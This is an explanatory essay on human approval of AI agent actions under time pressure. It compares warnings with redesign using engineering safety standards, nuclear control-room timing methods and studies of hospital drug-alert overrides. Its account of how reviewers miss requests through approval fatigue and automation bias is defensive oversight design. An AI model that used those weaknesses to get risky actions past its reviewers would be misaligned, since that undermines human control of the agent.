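# Human review of AI actions under time pressure: warnings to reviewers and the redesign of oversight

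## The choice between warning reviewers and redesigning their work

Human review of AI actions means that a person approves, vetoes or checks what an AI system does. In a common case, a developer tells a coding agent to clean up a project and turns to other work. A few minutes later, the agent displays a command that would delete a folder, with buttons to allow or refuse it. The developer has seconds to work out what the folder holds, whether anything still depends on it and whether deleting it is part of the task.

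An AI agent is an AI system that carries out actions itself in pursuit of a task, such as running commands or calling a web service. A chatbot that suggests a command leaves a person to run it. An approval gate is a point at which an agent's action waits until a person allows it. Some systems instead use a veto window, a set time in which a person may stop an action that otherwise goes ahead. If an agent tries to delete a folder and nobody responds, the folder stays in place under an approval gate but is deleted once a veto window ends. A safe default is an outcome that causes no harm when nobody responds, and in this example only the approval gate has one.

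A veto window has a built-in time limit, but reviewers can also feel time pressure at a gate, which formally has no limit. The agent works much faster than its reviewer and has to stop while it waits for approval. One reviewer may also oversee several agents. If together they send 150 requests an hour, she has 24 seconds for each, even if she does nothing else, and she usually has deadlines of her own.

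### The time test

Two lengths of time decide whether such a review can work. The review window runs from the moment a reviewer can first see an action to the moment after which nobody can prevent or undo its effect. The time required is what a person needs to notice the request, understand it, decide and act. Review can work only if

*notice + understand + decide + act < review window.*

Passing this test guarantees little, since a reviewer with plenty of time may still judge wrongly. But when a review fails it, her skill hardly matters. Either the action takes effect before she has finished, or she answers before she has understood it and is guessing. At an approval gate, where the window has no fixed end, the right-hand side is the time she can spare, which is 24 seconds in the case above.

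In an invented example, a reviewer has 30 seconds to veto a command that deletes a folder. She needs 10 seconds to notice the message, 25 to understand the command, 8 to decide and 2 to press the button, for a total of 45. A loud alarm might let her notice the message in 1 second, but she would still need 36 seconds, and the folder would be gone before she could press the button. Even if she noticed the message instantly, she would be 5 seconds late.

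An alarm of this kind is a warning, which here means any signal (an alert, a prompt, a reminder) that is meant to get a person to pay attention or act but leaves the hazard in place. It can reduce only the time the reviewer takes to notice a request. Clearer wording may also reduce the time she takes to understand it, but she still has to read the request and, if the agent wrote it, decide whether to trust it.

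Redesign can give the reviewer more time or remove the need for review. If the system keeps deleted folders in a store for a day, the window grows from 30 seconds to 24 hours, and the 45 seconds are no longer a problem. If the agent's account has no permission to delete anything, there are no deletions to review. Both changes are examples of hazard removal, a design change that makes the harmful event impossible or keeps it reversible, whatever the reviewer does. Lengthening the veto window from 30 seconds to ten minutes also meets this definition, but less clearly, because somebody still has to respond within the ten minutes.

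### The hierarchy of controls

Engineers faced this choice with presses, solvents and aircraft long before AI agents existed. They use the hierarchy of controls, which ranks removing a hazard above guarding against it, and guarding above warnings and training.

A widely used version in the United States comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its *Hierarchy of Controls* lists five levels in order of preference: elimination, substitution of something safer, engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation, administrative controls such as training, rest breaks and slower line speeds, and personal protective equipment. The first three are preferred because they work "without significant human interaction".

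*MIL-STD-882E*, the U.S. Department of Defense's standard for system safety, ranks warning devices fourth among five ways to deal with a hazard. Designers first try to eliminate the hazard through design. If they cannot, they change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe, then add engineered features that interrupt it, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective gear. The standard advises against relying on that last group alone where an accident could kill someone or cost a million dollars or more. It also grades the probability of an accident from A (frequent) to F (eliminated). Training and warnings may make an accident improbable, but under the standard no amount of either can move a hazard to F.

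For machinery, the international standard ISO 12100 has three steps. The designer begins with inherently safe design, goes on to safeguarding, and deals with whatever risk remains through "information for use", which covers signs, signals, manuals and advice on training. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft of a second edition, notes that only the first step can eliminate a hazard. Its reason for the order is that features built into a machine tend to go on working, whereas guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may not follow information. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003) gave the same reason in almost the same words, so the argument has survived more than twenty years of revision. (The new edition is not final: DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, gives 14 September 2026 as the end of public comment.)

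The ISO draft also includes something similar to the time test. It lists factors that a designer can consider when estimating a risk, including how quickly a hazardous situation leads to harm ("suddenly", "quickly" or "slowly") and whether a person's reflexes and agility are enough to avoid that harm.

The table compares the versions, which match only approximately. The last column shows each rank applied to the folder deletion.

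| | CDC | Department of Defense | ISO | The folder deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Elimination, substitution | Design selection, design alteration | Inherently safe design | The agent's account cannot delete, or deleted folders stay recoverable for a day |
| Guard against it | Engineering controls | Engineered features and devices | Safeguarding | A hard stop on commands that touch the folder |
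| Warn | No separate level | Warning devices | Information for use | A red alert on the request |
| Train and instruct | Administrative controls (protective equipment ranks below them) | Signs, procedures, training, protective equipment | Information for use | A course or checklist for reviewers |

A hard stop is a block that a person cannot simply click past, so an "Are you sure?" box with a Yes button is a warning, even if its text is large.

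### Why warnings rank low

In *Warnings and Warning Labels*, an essay on human factors (the study of how people use equipment), Marc Green lists four steps that must happen for a warning to work: the user must notice it, read it, understand it, and comply. Any of these steps can fail. After hot coffee burned a customer, McDonald's pointed to the warning on its cup, but few people read their cups. A nurse may notice the label on a vial but go by its color and inject the wrong drug. Children have mistaken the skull and crossbones on poison for a sign of pirate food. People who understand a warning still weigh the trouble of obeying it. In one study Green describes, users were more willing to follow a warning to wear safety gloves when the gloves came attached to the product.

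A warning works only if the reviewer completes all four steps, so even a small failure rate at each step adds up. If she completes each step 90 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, she completes all four about 66 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 99 percent per step, the result is about 96 percent, and about four in every hundred dangerous requests still go through. The catch rate of a reviewer or an automatic check is the share of dangerous or faulty items it stops; the section on coding agents gives measured catch rates for permission prompts. The reviewer has to stay alert on every request, while a designer who removes the agent's permission to delete has to do it correctly once and then make sure nobody restores it.

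Repetition makes a warning even less likely to work. Green observes in a companion essay, *Safety Hierarchy*, that warnings work best on people who are new to a task and already believe in the danger, and worst where people perceive no risk, which is where they most need warnings. Users have also learned over a lifetime that warnings are common and accidents are rare.

In the review of AI actions, approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with answering many similar requests, most of them harmless. By the hundredth request of the day, the reviewer is approving out of habit.

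Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A reviewer can show it even on the first request, just because the agent's explanation sounds competent. The EU's AI Act names automation bias in its rules on human oversight.

### What studies of warnings and redesign have measured

Researchers can test the ranking against injury records. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 interventions. Of the studies, 16 were randomized trials, 30 compared groups before and after a change, and 54 took repeated measurements over time. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, especially when they worked without anyone at the workplace having to decide to use them. Safety training achieved little by itself, although Dyreborg and colleagues stress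 that it may still be essential alongside other measures.

Only about a third of the studies in the review were of high quality, the search ended in July 2015, and the interventions varied so much that the team could pool the numbers for only some of them. The review also measured injuries, so its result applies only by analogy to a person reading commands on a screen. The analogy seems fair on the point relevant here, that a measure works less well when it depends on somebody choosing to use it.

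Research on warning labels is more favorable to warnings. Anna Grummon and Marissa Hall combined experiments on sugary drinks and found that labels could significantly reduce both purchases and the intention to drink them, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Warnings on sugary drinks could reduce consumer purchasing and consumption*. UNC Hussman's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* reports a meta-analysis with the findings stated in its title. Labels that explain how to use a product safely seem to change behavior more than labels that ask people to give something up, which is mildly encouraging for people who write alerts.

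Green thinks that such experiments make warnings look more effective than they are. He argues that warnings frequently fail outside university laboratories, and adds that some would say they usually do. Both sides may be right, because they measure success differently. A label on a bottle succeeds as a public-health measure if it slightly shifts the average choice of a large population, and nobody has to respond to it within half a minute. An alert on an agent's request has to get one particular person to answer correctly on the one request that matters, perhaps after a few hundred that didn't, so a small shift in the average response would be a poor safeguard for a database.

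### The rule in American product law

Courts have reached a similar ranking in deciding injury lawsuits. The reference text is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American case law that judges may adopt or decline. Its section 2, comment l, requires a manufacturer to adopt a safer design, where one is reasonably available, rather than rely on a warning that leaves significant risk. The comment states, "Warnings are not, however, a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design," because users may not receive a warning, may be inattentive, or may lack enough motivation to follow it.

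The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) illustrates the rule. Roberto Martinez was mounting a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim when the tire exploded. A prominent label on the tire told users never to combine those two sizes and showed a worker being thrown into the air. His family did not claim that the label was inadequate. But Martinez had just taken a 16-inch tire off the same rim, so he believed the rim measured 16 inches and could have read the label and still gone ahead. A warning helps only people who know they are in the situation it describes, and a reviewer who is mistaken about which folder a command will delete does not know this.

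His lawyers blamed the tire's design, arguing that a stronger bead (the ring of wire that holds a tire to its rim) would have prevented the explosion. Competitors had adopted such a bead by the early 1980s, and Goodrich did so in 1991, a year after making this tire. Goodrich replied that the tire was safe for anyone who followed the label. It relied on a comment in the older Restatement that let sellers assume people would read and heed a warning. The court refused to follow that comment and upheld the award of damages. One of Goodrich's own engineers had agreed at trial that people may not see a warning but will always encounter the design.

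The ruling favors safer design over warnings only within limits. The Texas Supreme Court let the jury weigh warnings as one factor, and it required the injured person to show that the alternative design would not create equal or greater danger. Comment l accepts that adequate warnings are normally enough when no reasonable alternative design exists. The dissenting judges would have held the tire reasonably safe because of its label, and their view had some support, since few mismatch accidents involving tires with that label had come to light. None of this settles who is liable when an AI agent deletes somebody's data. The court's reasoning still applies to AI oversight because it rests on how people treat warnings, and they are unlikely to treat them better on a screen.

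### Objections to the ranking

The hierarchy is a rule of judgment, as some of its supporters insist. Ralph Barnett, one of its early proponents, wrote in 1985 that it came from "consensus, not research" and that numerous counterexamples disprove it as a general law. In Compliance's *Navigating the “Safety Hierarchy”*, an article for product engineers, quotes him with approval. Green, despite his doubts about warnings, also calls the hierarchy a rule of thumb rather than a scientific principle. He finds that authors disagree about the lower ranks, and he suspects that training sometimes works better than warnings. Those authors still all give a low rank to measures that depend on the user's behavior. Dyreborg and colleagues have since supplied some of the research Barnett found lacking, at least for workplace injuries.

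In Compliance makes a more practical complaint, that the ranking doesn't specify how much cost or lost usefulness justifies a manufacturer in moving down from design to guards, or from guards to warnings. The same problem arises with AI agents. An agent with no permissions is perfectly safe but does no work, so somebody has to decide which permissions are worth their risk, and the ranking doesn't provide a way to make that decision.

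Redesign can also create new hazards. Laughery and Wogalter, in *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*, point out that a nonflammable propellant for hair spray would be no improvement if it were extremely toxic to the eyes. The American ban on chlorofluorocarbons in sprays protected the ozone layer but, by their account, left users with a greater hazard than before. With an AI agent, keeping deleted folders for a day also keeps personal data that somebody wanted erased, and holding every command delays urgent repairs as well as mistakes. Under the ISO draft, designers should check for new hazards after each measure and consider whether people will have a reason to bypass it, for instance because it slows their work.

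Some hazards cannot be removed because the product needs them to work. The green transformer boxes in American yards and parking lots, for example, must contain high voltage. In the 1970s, small children crawled into boxes that workers had accidentally left unlocked. Manufacturers could not seal the boxes, because repair crews needed access, or cut power to the whole neighborhood whenever a door opened. They made the boxes harder to get into and added a label, "Mr. Ouch", designed and tested to scare children off. According to the In Compliance article, no child is known to have been hurt by a labeled box since the early 1980s, and the label deserves much of the credit. That may be right, but the boxes had also become harder to open, and there was no comparison group.

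Barnett also pointed out that cars and aircraft have hundreds of hazards that designers cannot remove, and that if each gets its own warning, the warnings lose their effect because there are so many. Barnett was describing approval fatigue decades before coding agents. Every alert on a harmless request leaves reviewers with less attention for a dangerous one.

Laughery and Wogalter defend ranking warnings third and last, because warnings are less reliable, but they write that this is no reason to omit them where they are appropriate. A designer can also combine measures from the hierarchy, as when a power station has a fence with a warning sign on it. They object to using a warning in place of an easy redesign. Their example is a turkey fryer, a pot of hot oil on three legs that tips over when somebody bumps it. The manual tells owners to keep children and pets away, but a fourth leg would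 do more to prevent accidents.

Their harder example is the reclining car seat. A passenger who lies back in a moving car loses the protection of the shoulder belt, and most people don't know this. Manufacturers warn about it in the owner's manual. They could build seats that recline less, but customers like the feature, and it lets a tired driver stop and sleep. Laughery and Wogalter describe a guard, a switch that keeps the seat from reclining while the engine runs and the car from driving off while the seat is down. Drivers can still sleep in a parked car, and the protection doesn't depend on anyone reading the manual. In the review of AI actions, a restriction can likewise apply only where the action is dangerous, so that an agent may delete freely in a scratch copy of the project but not at all in the original.

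The one real advantage of warnings is that they are cheap and quick to add. CDC treats the lower levels of the hierarchy of controls as useful while an employer is still putting better controls in place. But these temporary measures tend to stay. *Rethinking the Hierarchy of Controls*, a March 2026 trade article in Occupational Health & Safety, reports that many organizations start at the bottom, with protective gear, and respond to an accident with stricter rules and more gear. Makers of gas water heaters did eventually redesign their product. Vapor from spilled gasoline could reach the pilot light and explode, and the industry first responded with new labels and a public education program. Four years later it decided to enclose the pilot light and place it higher. According to In Compliance, the whole effort, including both the labels and the redesign, took 17 years.

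## Nuclear control rooms: plants built to need no quick human action

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. If cooling water stops flowing, the fuel can overheat and melt. Operators could start spare pumps by hand, but first they would have to work out what had failed. Designers therefore make the most urgent safety functions automatic. When sensors detect a fault, the reactor shuts down and emergency pumps start.

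Engineers who analyze a plant's safety assume that nobody does anything useful for a set time after an accident begins. A common figure is thirty minutes, which German and British regulators have long used. Operators may act sooner, but the plant has to stay safe for that period if they do nothing. The designer makes the time available to operators longer than any reasonable estimate of the time they need.

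Some newer plants are designed to give operators much more time. Westinghouse's AP1000 cools its fuel with stored water, gravity and natural circulation, and its designers intend it to stay safe for 72 hours without operator action or outside power.

In the United States, designers can use the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, which sets how much time a plant must allow before its safety analysis may count on an operator to act. If an action cannot meet these time requirements, the plant needs an automatic protection system or a redesign, according to GlobalSpec's summary of the standard. GlobalSpec's entry for a different edition also lists avoiding an excessive burden on operators as an aim. *Issue 27*, from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), records that reviews of plant designs and emergency procedures had raised doubts about which safety actions could be left to people, and refers to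 a 1978 plan for settling the criteria.

A rule of this kind also has to define when the clock starts. In January 2008 a commenter on an NRC draft about manual actions asked, "Less than 30 minutes from what?" The time could run from the start of the event or from the moment the control room detects it. If a fault stays hidden for 20 minutes, a 30-minute allowance counted from its start leaves the operators 10 minutes.

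### The alarms at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve was closed.

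More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones so operators could concentrate on the rest. Each alarm may have been reasonable by itself, but together they made the situation harder to understand and did not correct the operators' belief about the valve.

The emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators throttled them back because they thought the system held too much water. The valve leaked for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor's core melted. So automatic protection can fail if people under pressure are free to turn it down. A designer who wants to remove the need for quick action also has to consider what operators who misunderstand the plant's condition might do in the meantime.

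### When plants relied on people instead of barriers

Some safety functions in a nuclear plant do not start automatically. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged cables for several sets of safety equipment that were supposed to back each other up, because the cables ran too close together. The NRC responded in 1980 with rules for separating such equipment. Where two of these sets share a fire area, a plant can separate them with a barrier that resists fire for three hours. If the area has fire detectors and automatic extinguishers, the plant can instead use a one-hour barrier or keep the sets more than 20 feet apart with nothing combustible between them.

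In the early 1990s NRC found that Thermo-Lag, a material many plants used for these barriers, would not resist fire for the required time. It told plants to upgrade the material or find another way to comply. Years later, inspectors found that some plants had done neither and were relying, without NRC approval, on workers to go out during a fire and set valves and electrical breakers by hand. At a meeting in 2002 an industry representative said that the practice was widespread and had begun before the problems with Thermo-Lag.

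These plants had moved down the hierarchy of controls, from a safeguard that works unattended to a procedure that someone has to carry out in time. NRC accepted that this might be safe in some cases and began to write a rule, but dropped it because it would not have reduced the number of plants asking for exemptions. NRC kept the draft rule's criteria in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), a 2007 guide for staff who review exemption requests. The guide covers only actions outside the control room after a fire, and a plant that meets its criteria does not necessarily satisfy the fire rules.

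### How a regulator tests a human action

The plant's engineers first calculate the time available, which the NRC defines as the time from the cue for an action to the harm that follows if nobody acts. This closely matches the review window. They base the calculation on the physics of the plant and the likely course of the fire. Because a fire can damage a cable at any moment, they have to assume that the equipment fails when that would leave the crew the least time.

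Next comes the time required, which has two parts. Diagnosis time covers examining the information, recognizing that an action is needed and deciding to take it. Implementation time covers everything after that, including fetching keys and tools, walking to the equipment, operating it and checking that it worked. The plant then has to show that

*diagnosis + implementation + extra time ≤ time available.*

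In an example from the NRC's guide, a fire threatens the pumps and valves of a cooling system, and two workers have to secure the backup set. Detecting and locating the fire takes 5 minutes. The workers need 3 more to reach the control room and get their instructions, then 4 to walk to their positions and call in by radio, so nobody operates any cooling equipment until minute 12. Switching pumps, pulling breakers, closing a valve, walking to another room and confirming the result take another 12 minutes, 24 in all. A louder fire alarm could shorten only part of the 5 minutes spent detecting and locating the fire.

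NRC wants a plant to measure these times, not just estimate them, by timing at least one established crew, picked at random, as it carries out the actions. The plant must not choose its most recently trained crew or let people prepare. Tools have to be in their normal places, and a valve handwheel that is usually stiff should be stiff in the test. Workers who would need breathing equipment in a real fire should put it on. The control room crew also takes part, working from simulated instrument readings, and has to recognize the need for the action on its own.

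The NRC distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable. An action is reliable if different crews can repeat it under somewhat different conditions with a high rate of success.

The test also requires that anyone who may have to perform the action not be fighting the fire or running the control room at the same time. The crew must have written procedures, regular training, and instruments that the fire will not disable. If smoke could seriously reduce visibility, the plant should generally not rely on the action.

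When a crew fails the demonstration, the plant can change the crew's route, store equipment closer or divide the work among more people, then try again. It can also refine its calculation of the time available if the first one was too cautious. If none of this works, NRC directs the plant back to physical protection, such as barriers with detectors and automatic extinguishers. The amount of analysis needed depends on the time available. A simple action with several hours to spare needs only a short justification. For a complicated action with tens of minutes at most, NRC warns that its criteria may not be enough to judge it.

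### How much extra time is enough

A rehearsal leaves out much of what slows people down in a fire, such as water on the floor, a locked door, a failed radio or fear of the smoke. To estimate these delays, the NRC convened six experts in April and May 2004, while it was still writing the rule. They included inspectors, a former reactor operator, and specialists in fire risk and human factors.

The panel went through several cases step by step, and each expert estimated how much longer each step might take in a real fire. For the 24-minute example, their totals ranged from about 1.25 to almost 2 times the rehearsed time. In a harder version, where the fire had already closed three valves, the rehearsed time was 32 minutes and the experts added between 11.2 and 27.5 minutes. NRC describes this as an increase of roughly 50 to 100 percent, but the figures give 35 to 86 percent. The experts agreed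 on a factor of at least 2, partly to leave time for people to notice and correct their own mistakes, so an action that took 24 minutes in rehearsal would need at least 48 minutes available.

NRC does not require plants to use the factor of 2. It kept the exercise as an appendix to show plants how they might reason about the problem. NRC had turned to experts because a database search found no directly applicable measurements. Before convening the panel, it had also considered ANSI/ANS-58.8, but judged that the standard's data were too broad, probably too cautious for most of these actions, and lacked a clear technical basis.

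The general point that people underestimate how long they will take has better support. In one extreme case the panel knew of, a plant estimated 30 minutes for a complex set of actions that took nearly 90 in a fairly realistic demonstration. In section 1's invented example, the reviewer needed 45 seconds to stop a folder from being deleted. If that figure came from a calm rehearsal, doubling it would give 90 seconds. Even 90 might be too short if the figure was somebody's guess.

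### From minutes to error probabilities

The NRC's comparison gives a yes-or-no answer, but risk analysts also want to know how likely a crew is to fail when it has a given amount of time. In human reliability analysis, they assign probabilities to human errors so they can combine those probabilities with the failure rates of pumps and valves.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, published in 1983, is one of the founding works of human reliability analysis. It sets out a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). THERP's nominal diagnosis curve gives the probability that a control room crew has still not correctly diagnosed an abnormal event after a given time. The values analysts usually quote are near-certain failure at 1 minute, about 1 in 10 at 10 minutes and about 1 in 1,000 at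 30 minutes. Between 10 and 30 minutes, each additional 10 minutes reduces the chance of failure by a factor of ten.

SPAR-H, a later and simpler method, starts from a base error rate and multiplies it. According to the reference page *SPAR-H*, the base rates are 1 in 100 for a diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out a known procedure. Eight factors then raise or lower them, among them stress, complexity, experience and available time. The multipliers for time available for diagnosis include these:

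- If the crew cannot diagnose the problem in the time it has, failure is certain.
- If it has about two thirds of the average time needed, the error rate is ten times the base rate.
- If it has enough time on average, the base rate applies.
- If it has between one and two times the average time needed, and also more than 30 minutes, the error rate is a tenth of the base rate.

Suppose a crew has 20 minutes between an alarm and damage to the plant. It needs 1 minute to notice the alarm and 8 to carry out the response, leaving 11 for diagnosis. Crews take 16 minutes on average to diagnose this fault. Eleven is about two thirds of 16, so SPAR-H multiplies the base rate of failed diagnosis by ten, from 1 percent to 10 percent. THERP's curve gives about 8 percent, if the points at 10 and 30 minutes are joined by a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

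Now suppose a larger water tank doubles the window to 40 minutes. Noticing and acting still take 9 minutes, so all of the extra time goes to diagnosis, which gets 31 minutes, almost three times as long as before. SPAR-H now gives 1 in 1,000, and THERP gives about the same.

A perfect alarm, which the crew noticed instantly, would add only one minute to the original 11. The table compares the two improvements.

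| | Time for diagnosis | Failure, THERP | Failure, SPAR-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-minute window | 11 minutes | about 8% | 10% |
| 20-minute window, perfect alarm | 12 minutes | about 6% | 10% (nearest step) |
| 40-minute window | 31 minutes | about 0.1% | 0.1% |

These figures cover only diagnosis. At SPAR-H's base rate, the crew also makes an error in carrying out the response 1 time in 1,000. This barely changes the total error rate for the short window, but doubles it to about 1 in 500 for the long one, and more time to think would reduce it little further.

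The hundredfold gain is uncertain because it depends on where SPAR-H sets its time thresholds. If the crew had 29 minutes instead of 31, it would lose the bonus for having more than 30, and the result would be 1 in 100. One worksheet for this kind of analysis, in an NRC document, uses fixed times instead. Less than 20 minutes is barely adequate, with the same multiplier of ten, and about 30 minutes is nominal. On those values, doubling the window improves the odds tenfold. The agreement between THERP and SPAR-H is also weak evidence for either, because most of SPAR-H's multipliers can be traced to THERP.

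### Where the numbers come from

According to an older NRC document, there is virtually no objective data on how operators behave in a severe reactor accident, because such accidents are rare and human performance under that kind of stress is hard to measure. Another reason it gives is that most urgent safety actions are automatic, so analysts have concentrated on the equipment.

Analysts have filled the gap with expert judgment. *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities* (Seaver and Stillwell, 1983) describes ways to do this, and NRC's fire panel used one of them twenty years later. Experts on a panel can all err in the same direction, particularly if a dominant member persuades the others, which NRC itself lists as a weakness of the method. Multiplying several small error probabilities for a string of human actions can also imply that a crew almost never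 fails. Analysts distrust such low results, and some set a minimum value for the combined probability.

Full-scale simulators have since supplied measured timings. Some researchers have used them to draw separate curves for groups of similar tasks, where earlier methods depended heavily on subjective estimates. Others have run experiments in simulators of modern control rooms and adjusted the probabilities in an existing time curve to fit the errors they observed, so the result still includes some of the original judgment. *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (Jung, 2024) uses simulator records to study how long crews take to diagnose unexpected events and what kinds of mistakes they make.

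Simulators also made it possible to test the methods themselves. In a U.S. study published by the NRC, several teams of analysts applied each method and compared their predictions, so the researchers could separate differences between methods from differences between analysts, which an earlier international study had not resolved. The NRC developed IDHEAS, a newer family of methods, partly to reduce disagreement between analysts. Its version for plants at power models uncertainty about time. For the general version, NRC staff searched the literature extensively for data on human error. The newer work makes it harder to defend one curve for every task, but it doesn't undermine the finding that crews need time to diagnose a fault and fail more often when they have too little.

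### From a control room to a prompt

These probabilities should not be applied directly to someone reviewing an AI agent. The curves describe trained crews who work together from written procedures and know from an alarm that something is wrong. The developer in section 1 usually works alone and has no procedure for the command on the screen. She also has other duties, which NRC would not accept for a worker a plant relies on in a fire. Most importantly, the agent's request looks like the harmless ones before it, so she has to suspect a problem before she can diagnose it. The curves leave out that step because they start at the alarm.

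In some ways, the reviewer's task is easier than a nuclear operator's. A command that deletes a folder is much simpler than a failing cooling system, so she may understand it in 25 seconds rather than 16 minutes. She also doesn't have to put on breathing equipment and walk to a valve.

The NRC's testing method applies to AI oversight better than its numbers do. A company that relies on people to stop dangerous commands could time its reviewers on realistic ones. It would pick reviewers at random, without notice, during their usual work, and compare the slower times with the time they would really have to stop a command. It would have to mix some dangerous commands in with ordinary requests, because reviewers who know a test has begun are already looking for trouble. If the reviewers failed, the company could reorganize the work and test again or stop relying on them for that action, as a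 plant can when its crew fails its demonstration.

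## Hospital prescribing: pop-up alerts, hard stops and removal

Many hospital doctors prescribe through software that checks each new order against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and shows an alert if it finds a possible problem before the order goes through. The doctor's situation is closer to that of the developer in section 1 than a reactor crew's is. She works alone, she has already decided what she wants, other patients are waiting, and most of the alerts she sees turn out not to matter. Researchers have measured how doctors respond to these alerts since the early 2000s. Hospitals have also tried blocking dangerous orders and removing dangerous drugs from wards.

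Suppose a patient takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. People who take both are much more likely to bleed. The alert describes the interaction and the harm it could cause. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, it often also recommends monitoring the patient, changing a dose or stopping one of the drugs. What the doctor must do next depends on how the hospital has set up the alert. A common arrangement has three levels:

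- An information-only alert appears on the screen and needs no response.
- An interruptive alert stays there until she cancels the order or gives a reason for continuing, usually from a menu.
- A hard stop refuses the order unless she gives up one of the two drugs.

Some hospitals let a third party, such as a pharmacist, override a hard stop. In a review reported by the trade publication TechTarget, a Yale team still counts these as hard stops because the doctor cannot get past them alone. Information-only and interruptive alerts are both warnings, since the doctor can continue after a click or two.

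### How often doctors override alerts

A doctor overrides an alert when she goes ahead with the order anyway. A 2006 review of 17 papers found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Newer reviews give similar figures. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 articles and put the rate for interaction alerts at 90 percent. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, and found a rate of about 80 percent. The studies differ too much for either average to predict the rate at a particular hospital, but the lowest rate in the 2025 review was 55 percent.

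*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 323 alerts for every 100 drugs that doctors ordered for inpatients at two Saudi hospitals. At that rate, a doctor who ordered 30 drugs on a ward round would face about 97 alerts, which would take her about 16 minutes at 10 seconds each. Prescribers at the two hospitals overrode 95 percent of alerts, often without recording a reason.

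Overriding an alert isn't necessarily a mistake, because the doctor may have information that the software lacks. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. In most of them, clinicians or pharmacists judged whether the overrides were justified. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 percent. For allergy alerts it was at least 63 percent in every study that reported it, but for drug interaction alerts it ranged from 0 to 95 percent. Raters within a study mostly agreed with each other, so the variation probably comes from differences in hospitals, alerts and the criteria each team set.

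The most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. These may be good reasons, but as O'Sullivan and colleagues point out, "will monitor" is weak evidence about alert fatigue, and a doctor can choose it from a menu without having thought about the interaction.

Inappropriate overrides can harm patients. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, sampled 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Reviewers judged 68 percent of them appropriate. Many of the others put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage or serotonin syndrome, a drug reaction that can be fatal. Only five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for harm from drugs after inappropriate overrides, and all five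 found an increase.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Even a fairly accurate alert is wrong most of the time if dangerous orders are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 orders are dangerous, and that the software fires on 90 percent of the dangerous orders and 10 percent of the safe ones. It then gives 9 true alerts and 99 false ones. Only 9 alerts in 108, or 1 in 12, are true. In general, if *p* is the share of orders that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous orders that set off an alert, and *f* the share of safe orders that set one off, then

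*share of alerts that are true = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).*

A doctor who overrides every alert from this software will be right 11 times out of 12. A doctor who overrode all the false alerts and no others would have an override rate of 92 percent, which is close to the published averages. So an override rate alone doesn't show whether a doctor is being careful or has stopped reading the alerts.

Prescribers have good reason, from experience with the software, to stop reading its alerts. Each false alert takes a few seconds of their time with no benefit. Overriding a true alert often has no visible consequence, because many patients tolerate a risky drug combination, and one who doesn't may start to bleed days later, when another doctor is on duty. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the result as a form of automatism, in which clinicians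 override alerts out of habit, including true ones. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, a survey of doctors, more than half admitted that they sometimes delete alerts without reading them thoroughly.

The habit makes the alert almost useless as protection. If the software flags 9 of 10 dangerous orders and a doctor accepts 10 percent of alerts regardless of their content, she will act on an average of 0.9 of the 9 true alerts. She therefore catches an average of 9 percent of the dangerous orders.

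The table shows how changes to the software would affect its credibility, again for 1,000 orders of which 10 are dangerous.

| Software | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 99 | 1 in 12 |
| Detects every dangerous order | 10 | 99 | about 1 in 11 |
| Fires on 1 percent of safe orders instead of 10 | 9 | about 10 | about 1 in 2 |
| Fires on 1 percent of safe orders, but detects only 70 percent of dangerous ones | 7 | about 10 | about 2 in 5 |

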